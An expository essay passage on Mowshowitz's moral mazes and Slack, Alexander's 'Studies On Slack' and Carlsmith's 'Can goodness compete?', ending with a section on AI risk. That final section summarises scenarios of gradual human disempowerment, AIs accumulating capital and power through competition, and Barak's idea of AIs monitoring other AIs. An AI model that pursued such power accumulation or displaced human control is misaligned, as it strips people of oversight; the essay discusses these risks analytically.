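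Mazes are easier to prevent than to reverse, because the people who would have to reform them rose by following their rules. Mowshowitz also blames conditions outside the organization. A complex economy needs more large organizations, and richer people want more security, or at least the appearance of it. Regulations favor big companies, schools train people to please superiors, and managers from one maze prefer to deal with managers from another.

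Mazes eventually fail, which limits the damage they do. Their managers neglect long-term investment, the organization loses its ability to adapt, and a newer one takes its place. This is part of Mowshowitz's explanation of how the world can improve while so many particular institutions get worse. It is also why he objects to bailing out companies that are "too big to fail." A bailout saves jobs, but it also keeps the maze in business and its managers in charge.

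His claim that mazes have been spreading is harder to assess. A LessWrong writer pointed out in 2020 that Americans now change employers more readily and that many integrated companies have broken up, which should make mazes smaller and easier to escape. Another reader replied that companies used to promote managers from the shop floor, and those managers at least remembered the work, while many managers now arrive with business degrees and carry their habits from company to company. The first writer couldn't tell which effect was stronger.

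### Quitting and other remedies

Mowshowitz advises managers in a maze to quit, even if they will earn much less. He thinks people overestimate how badly this will go. They already do something difficult, so they can learn to do another difficult thing, and friends will mostly understand if they explain that the job was making them miserable. He advises anyone who truly can't leave to try to stop caring about promotion, or to take bold risks to get it.

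Mowshowitz advises people who run an organization to keep it small and limit its levels of management, which often means doing fewer things. They should avoid dealing with mazes and fire anyone who is turning their own organization into one, "no matter how painful that is." For society as a whole, he suggests simpler regulation, an end to corporate subsidies and perhaps the forced breakup of large companies. His most ambitious proposal is for somebody with several hundred million dollars to build what he calls a full alternative stack, which would let people do useful work without satisfying a maze at any point.

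### Are the managers trapped?

A commenter accepted that managers compete hard but asked what stopped them from leaving, since without a barrier to exit the competition would be merely perfect. Mowshowitz answered that managers have built their whole lives around the job. If they quit, they lose their income, their connections and the years they put in. They have also changed themselves in ways that make leaving painful, and some no longer know how to do any other useful work.

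The commenter replied that most of these aren't barriers to exit, because a barrier is a one-time loss caused by leaving, such as a cancellation fee. The years are gone whether the manager stays or not. Friends at work are a benefit of the job, like the salary, and someone who stays for them may simply prefer to stay. That left the pain of leaving and the loss of pay between jobs, and the second applies to almost everyone who changes employers.

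The commenter seems right about the definition, but people can lose in a competition even when there is no fee for leaving. Mowshowitz's example of the dollar auction shows how. Two people bid for a dollar, and the loser has to pay their bid too. A bidder who has offered 90 cents against a rival's 95 will lose 90 cents by stopping, but would break even by winning at a dollar. The rival might stop, so it makes sense for the bidder to offer a dollar. The rival then reasons the same way, and soon both have offered more than the dollar is worth.

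Managers could be in a similar position. Suppose ten of them compete for a promotion worth $300,000, and each gives up evenings worth $50,000 to them. Together they have given up $500,000 worth of evenings, and nine of them don't get the promotion. Each may still be right to stay, because connections inside the company are worth little elsewhere. But this argument holds only if managers misjudged their chances when they started, or enjoy the job less than they expected. A manager who likes the work and the colleagues may not be losing anything.

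### Too much competition or too little?

Another reader thought Mowshowitz had it backwards and that mazes come from too little competition. Restaurants compete as fiercely as almost any business, but they have few pointless jobs, and bad cooks don't last. Google and Microsoft can survive internal politics because patents and copyright protect their profits. On this view, reducing competition further would give office politicians more room.

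Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed less competition between companies, and meant that managers inside a company compete too hard with each other. One kind of competition can easily increase while the other decreases. A company with protected profits can survive while its managers spend their days on politics, fighting over those profits, so the company may have plenty of Slack while its managers have none.

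The restaurant examples don't show how much outside competition helps, because most restaurants are also small. One with an owner, a manager and twelve staff has only three levels, so Mowshowitz wouldn't expect a maze there even if it had no rivals. A fairer test would compare equally large companies in sheltered and competitive industries. Outside competition can also be slow. One commenter first wrote that the market is very hard to fool for long, but took that back after further discussion and conceded that the market might act too slowly to prevent or break up mazes.

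### A version without super-perfect competition

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (Raymond Arnold, 2023) keeps the argument about layers of management and drops the economics. Arnold, a LessWrong writer who had helped edit the series, found super-perfect competition plausible but harder to defend, and unnecessary for the practical conclusions. In his version, a growing company first promotes people based on rough measures of their work. Employees learn to do whatever scores well on those measures, then to pretend to do it. Eventually the managers who understand how this works stop thinking of it as pretending, and they treat reports as tokens to trade for loyalty and favors.

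Arnold's best example is about himself, and it shows that duplicated work doesn't require ruthless careerists. At Spotify he was building a tool to give new employees the right software and permissions when he found that someone in another office was building an overlapping one. They could have merged the projects or dropped one, but Arnold was surprised by how easily he thought of reasons to keep his own. Both men apparently kept going for another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished.

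A former middle manager at Google described a similar problem in the comments. Coaching subordinates made the team more productive but did nothing for the manager's career, because the only people who could vouch for the coaching were too junior for their word to count. A manager who wanted promotion had to spend that time impressing people higher up.

Another commenter asked why big corporations nevertheless make such good laptops, medicines and snacks, and keep improving them. Arnold agreed that this was confusing. He suggested that each extra layer of management might make growth less rewarding without making it harmful, or that companies might shelter their research departments from the rest. He also said the whole theory might be false.

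On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* who had spent more than ten years in middle management defended the job. Suppose the workers who make a product want it blue because blue is easier to make, marketing wants it red because red sells, and the warehouse wants it smaller so that it stacks. The machine operator shouldn't spend the day reading logistics reports, and the chief executive has bigger decisions to make. Somebody between them has to weigh the three requests, and two of the teams will probably conclude that the managers don't know what they are talking about. So workers' contempt for middle managers is weak evidence of a maze, and a company that refuses to hire managers may leave such disputes unresolved.

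### How common are mazes?

Mowshowitz acknowledged in a comment that studies are "basically not a thing anywhere in this sequence." He didn't think any existed and didn't know how one would do them. Apart from Jackall's interviews, he relied on his own jobs, his dealings with corporations and conversations with people he knew. Readers added their own experiences, which varied widely.

One reader's father was a middle manager at a Fortune 500 company and worked fewer hours than his child, who managed nobody. He once refused to move for the company because his family objected, and the company still promoted him later. Another reader's wife was a senior manager at a large charity that expected her to answer messages at all hours. A vice-president there kept his job after his program brought in a thousandth of the revenue he had projected, which left the whole charity about 25 percent short.

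In 2022 a senior engineer at a growing startup in the San Francisco Bay Area reported seeing almost no mazes there. When one began to form, the company moved the people responsible to other roles, because a startup that wastes effort may never make money. The engineer did spend a lot of time making good projects look good on the company's official measures. For example, a project the company would need in 18 months might also need a story about how it would help people get promoted. Another reader pointed out that startups are a poor test of a theory about large bureaucracies. A commenter on Arnold's post described a better test, an employer that more than tripled in size over about ten years, to 10,000 people, and ended up with roughly five layers of management. The commenter said most managers there did reasonable things because they were reasonable people and being ruthlessly political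 was too much work.

Mowshowitz gave several reasons not to rely on cheerful reports. People under the full pressure of a maze have no time to read a book-length series about it, and those who disagree with the series are the most likely to comment. People also fail to notice the maze they are in, and in the months after leaving several past jobs, he raised his own estimates of how maze-like they had been. These reasons may all be true, but they give him grounds to discount almost any contented manager's report. He did ask others to write case studies, especially one of Boeing, which he said had ignored a huge number of written warnings that it was building a dangerous plane.

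## Can slack survive competition?

Mowshowitz expects mazes to fail eventually because they have no Slack for adapting. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander argues that some slack makes competitors stronger, so competition between groups can favor those that allow their members some slack. He uses "slack" to mean an absence of competition, which is narrower than Mowshowitz's definition.

### Eyes in three parts

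Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only in three steps. Each part of the eye makes an animal eat 1 percent more food, and the parts are useless until all three are there. An animal with a complete eye would easily beat its blind rivals, but one with a single part is slightly worse off than one with none. This is a fitness valley, a series of steps that each leave a competitor worse off until the last one leaves it better off. (Real eyes probably didn't have to cross one, since biologists think each step was useful.)

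If the least fit animals always die, Part 1 disappears as soon as it arises. Luck has to matter enough for some of its carriers to survive. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to a whole population:

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

Here *N* is the number of breeding animals and *s* is the mutation's effect on how many offspring a carrier has. Suppose needing 1 percent more food means having 1 percent fewer offspring, so *s* = −0.01.

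| Breeding animals | Chance that a new Part 1 spreads to all | Chance if Part 1 cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 12 quintillion | 0.05% |

In a population of 10, luck matters so much that Part 1's disadvantage makes little difference, which supports Alexander's suggestion that small islands and isolated valleys could help. Plentiful food would help too. If eating 1 percent more reduced an animal's offspring by only 0.01 percent, then compared with a mutation that has no effect on offspring, Part 1 would do about as well among 1,000 animals as it does here among 10.

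Some competition is still necessary for a complete eye to spread once it has evolved. If the eye raised the number of offspring by 10 percent, it would have an 18 percent chance of spreading through a population of 1,000. With no selection, its chance would be 1 in 2,000. So Alexander concludes that the animals need something between total competition and none.

But large populations produce more mutants, an advantage the table leaves out. Daniel Weissman and colleagues showed in 2009 that a large asexual population can cross a fitness valley without the early steps spreading to everyone. Suppose each of 20 million asexual animals has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of gaining the next part. About 20,000 of them would carry Part 1 at any time, about 10 would carry Parts 1 and 2, and a complete eye would appear roughly once in 10,000 generations. At the same mutation rate, Part 1 alone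 would take about 120,000 generations to spread through the population of 10.

Alexander's claim that the eye needs weak competition to evolve is therefore true only if even a 1 percent handicap kills almost at once. If the handicap kills slowly, enough attempts can replace slack. Thousands of startups might find a difficult invention in a similar way, though most would go bankrupt first.

People can also see what lies on the other side of a valley. *Studies On Slack* gives the example of an inventor who could develop fusion power with $10 million and ten years, but needs work tomorrow. Investors can pay for the ten years in return for a share of the profits, a deal no animal can make. The same kind of valley protects a bad monopoly from competitors without investors. If Boeing became careless, a competitor could build a giant airplane factory and take its customers, but would lose money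 for years before selling a plane.

### Rules that limit competition

On another of Alexander's planets, a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once an eon. Shielded animals need 1 percent more energy, so unshielded animals take over between flares, and the next flare kills almost every animal on the planet. Their descendants would be safer if all the animals kept their shields, but unshielded neighbors will outcompete any animal that keeps its shield.

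Alexander's solution is two-layer selection, in which groups compete with each other but have rules that limit competition among their members. His best example is cancer. Selection among cells favors those that divide fastest, but people descend from ancestors whose bodies controlled such cells long enough to have children, so they inherit several defenses. A person's cells start with the same genes and have little to compete over. Damaged cells can destroy themselves, immune cells kill others, and most cell lines can divide only a limited number of times.

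Companies have rules too. Each worker might prefer to watch videos all day, and each executive might gain from office politics, but a company where everyone does these things will lose customers to one that rewards good work. Alexander expects the better rules to spread over time. Mowshowitz's mazes are companies where this selection happens too slowly, if at all.

Slack needs the same kind of solution. A researcher who spends three years on a hard problem may lose the job to a colleague who publishes five fashionable papers a year. A university can prevent this by giving good researchers tenure. If tenure produces better research, competition between universities should spread the practice. Alexander admits this is optimistic, because universities also resist change and chase prestige.

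A LessWrong reviewer disputes that tenure spread because universities without it died out, since universities existed for centuries before tenure became common. The reviewer credits its spread to teachers who organized in the 19th century, and suggests that tenure may help a university mainly by attracting famous academics who bring in grants. Alexander's theory allows for universities copying a successful rival without any of them dying out. But if they copied tenure to attract famous academics, its spread is little evidence that slack improves research.

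Alexander also uses an insect experiment to show that selection between groups fails without shared rules. In his account, scientists killed off the groups that grew too large and rewarded the small ones, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, the insects began to eat each other's young.

The biologist Michael Wade published this experiment, on flour beetles, in 1976, and its results were more mixed than Alexander's account suggests. Some of the populations he selected for small size did become more cannibalistic than the controls. In others the beetles took longer to mature or produced fewer offspring, which Alexander says didn't happen. Nobody enforced any rule on them. A few beetles from a surviving population founded each new one, so beetles in the same population were closely related, and populations differed enough for Wade to select among them. Fast breeders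 still had an advantage inside each population, so a newcomer with different genes could have undone the restraint. Competition can therefore be limited without rules and punishment, though these may be more reliable.

### Bell Labs and Toyota

*Studies On Slack* applies these ideas to seven real-world cases, including research by monopolies. Bell Labs invented the transistor, the laser and Unix while its parent company, AT&T, had a monopoly on American telephone service. Xerox had a monopoly on photocopiers when its researchers developed laser printing and the graphical interface. Alexander attributes this to the ability of companies without competitors to pay for projects that may earn nothing for twenty years.

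He doesn't recommend monopoly on this basis. He points out that Xerox wasn't the first company to sell a personal computer, and that communist countries with one state monopoly per industry did badly. He also says he doesn't know whether strict antitrust law helps or hurts a country in the long run.

The LessWrong reviewer offered another explanation for the famous inventions. A monopoly employs nearly everyone in its industry, so it gets the credit for nearly everything the industry invents. Suppose one company makes 10 inventions a year, and after a breakup its ten successors make 2 each. Every successor looks less inventive than the old monopoly, but the industry now makes 20 inventions a year. We can't use a list of Bell Labs inventions to decide between this explanation and Alexander's, because nobody knows what a divided AT&T would have invented over the same years.

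His second case, Japanese cars, is more persuasive because the new methods were later tested in competition. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave Toyota and Nissan the slack to develop their own methods. Toyota's turned out to be more efficient than the American ones. American tariffs were low enough for Japanese cars to sell well in the United States, and this competition forced American companies to learn from the Japanese ones.

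Alexander invites readers who know more to correct this history. Even if it is accurate, one success doesn't show how often tariffs work. Australia also protected its carmakers for decades, but the last of them stopped building cars there in 2017. Toyota and Nissan still competed with each other behind Japan's tariffs, so neither could relax completely.

A commenter under *Studies On Slack* argued that slack gives mutations in animals more time to turn into something useful by chance, but people decide what to do with their slack. A selfish scientist with perfect job security might play video games all day, and a selfish monopolist might buy a yacht. The commenter concluded that the right amount of slack depends on how much people care about the work. Universities partly deal with this by making researchers prove themselves before they get tenure, although a researcher can lose interest afterwards.

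Competition between groups favors slack only if the slack benefits the group. A company that gives engineers ten years for a promising project may eventually beat its rivals, but in Alexander's model it gains nothing by giving them free evenings for choir practice unless rested engineers do better work. Art and friendship can survive this way if they make a group stronger, but Mowshowitz also wanted people to have Slack for things that are merely fun.

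### When something goes wrong

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz gives a different reason to think that total competition can't last. He argues that people under enough pressure stop investing in the future. They have fewer children, let roads and bridges decay, and no longer defend the norms they depend on. This saves money until a war or an epidemic arrives. Then the order collapses and a new one starts with more slack.

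This protects slack better when shocks come more often. Suppose 1 in 100,000 animals on the planet with solar flares loses its shield by mutation in each generation. In a population that starts fully shielded, unshielded animals would become the majority after about 700 generations. If a flare came every 100 generations, fewer than 2 animals in 1,000 would be unshielded when it struck. Frequent flares would keep nearly all the animals shielded without any rules, but almost none would still be shielded after an eon without flares.

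A commenter under *Perfect Competition* added that only slack that helps in a disaster gets this protection. That includes a grain reserve but probably not a poetry festival. A group might also give something up during a disaster and never get it back. Another commenter pointed out that a collapse may be good for civilization in the long run and still kill a large share of the people in it.

A third suggested that competition happens on several time scales at once. A company that spends a little on research will lose to its rivals this year but beat them in the long run. Suppose research costs a company 2 percent of its revenue and lowers its other costs by an extra half a percent each year. Its total costs are higher than its rivals' for four years and lower from then on. This can happen without any disasters, but the company needs some slack to begin with to survive the first four years.

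Mowshowitz recognized a limit to his argument. In a static world with very advanced technology, shocks might stop coming, and a society would then no longer suffer for using up its reserves. He called this "a huge problem that needs more attention" and left it out of the series.

### Competitors who don't want slack

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that judging Alexander's fears requires knowing how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are, even in the long run, and how well minds smarter than people would coordinate. If kindness puts a competitor at almost no disadvantage, or if very intelligent minds can easily make binding agreements, Alexander's gardener may be unnecessary. Carlsmith shared Alexander's worry that central control could produce a Stalin.

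In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith said that "Meditations on Moloch" doesn't adequately separate two problems. One is the multipolar trap, such as an arms race. All the competitors would like more slack, so they have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may help them enforce it. He is fairly optimistic about this problem.

The other problem arises when some competitors' goals give them an advantage. Often they don't, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can gather resources just as ruthlessly as someone who wants to fill it with paper clips. The two differ only in how they use the resources at the end. Carlsmith uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the assumption that goals give no such advantage, the "strategy-stealing assumption". If it holds, people with good values could go without slack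 for a long time and still have something to enjoy afterwards.

His main counterexample is a competitor he compares to locusts, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The paper-clip maker would agree to a slower race because it can't make paper clips from burned galaxies, but the locusts have no use for the galaxies they would save. People who refuse to lie, or who have to protect fragile human bodies, might also be at a disadvantage.

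Stopping locusts would probably mean preventing anyone from creating them, or at least keeping them weak. Carlsmith thinks the best futures require a good deal of this control, which frightens him because the same control could be used to stop all change or support a tyranny. He also isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and consciousness may come with intelligence. He still thinks nobody should risk such a world, because it could plausibly be terrible.

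### Mowshowitz on AI

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that people could lose control of their civilization without any AI rebellion, through a process they call gradual disempowerment. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they depended on people to work, fight and vote, and that dependence disappears as AI replaces people in these roles. Mowshowitz strongly agreed in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

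He wrote there that existing institutions often do a terrible job, but there is so much surplus that a terrible job is good enough. This is close to his earlier view that weak competition protects what people value. He expects AI to bring "much fiercer competition." A company that has a person approve every decision will lose to one that lets its AI decide, and governments and individuals face the same pressure. This can happen without the AIs disobeying anyone or conspiring.

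In 2019, Mowshowitz associated the danger with a static world in the distant future. He now expects it within years, while technology is changing very fast. If he is right, shocks offer people little protection, because the arrival of AI is itself a shock that favors whoever needs people least. AIs might keep plenty of slack for research and emergencies while people have none.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the paper that humans were never really in control, and that rival AIs would check each other's power. Mowshowitz answered that monkeys survive because many people want to keep them alive, not because humans check each other's power. A LessWrong commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also disagreed, doubting that people would lose their power if everyone had a loyal AI to represent their interests and kept control over their own property. *Thoughts on Gradual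 Disempowerment* similarly argues that the most convincing versions of the story involve either AIs with the wrong goals or a few people taking power. Mowshowitz's answer is that owners' control wouldn't last, because they would have to let their AIs act freely or lose to owners who did.

He made a similar argument about property in *Dos Capital*, around the beginning of 2026. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel had predicted that people who own capital would become enormously rich once robots did all the work. Mowshowitz replied that if AIs can own capital, the ones instructed to earn the highest returns will end up with all of it. In that case even the landlords from the argument with Wei Dai would eventually have nothing to spend. People whose work had no value wouldn't get food through markets. If people remained in control, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, so their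 slack would depend on who had the power to collect that tax.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not. The next month, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered whether people should plan to let AIs take charge. He doesn't want that outcome, which resembles Alexander's gardener, but the only alternative he knew of that wasn't at least as bad was not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had proposed using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep people in control. Mowshowitz liked Barak's post but noted that the plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak didn't know a good way to impose one.
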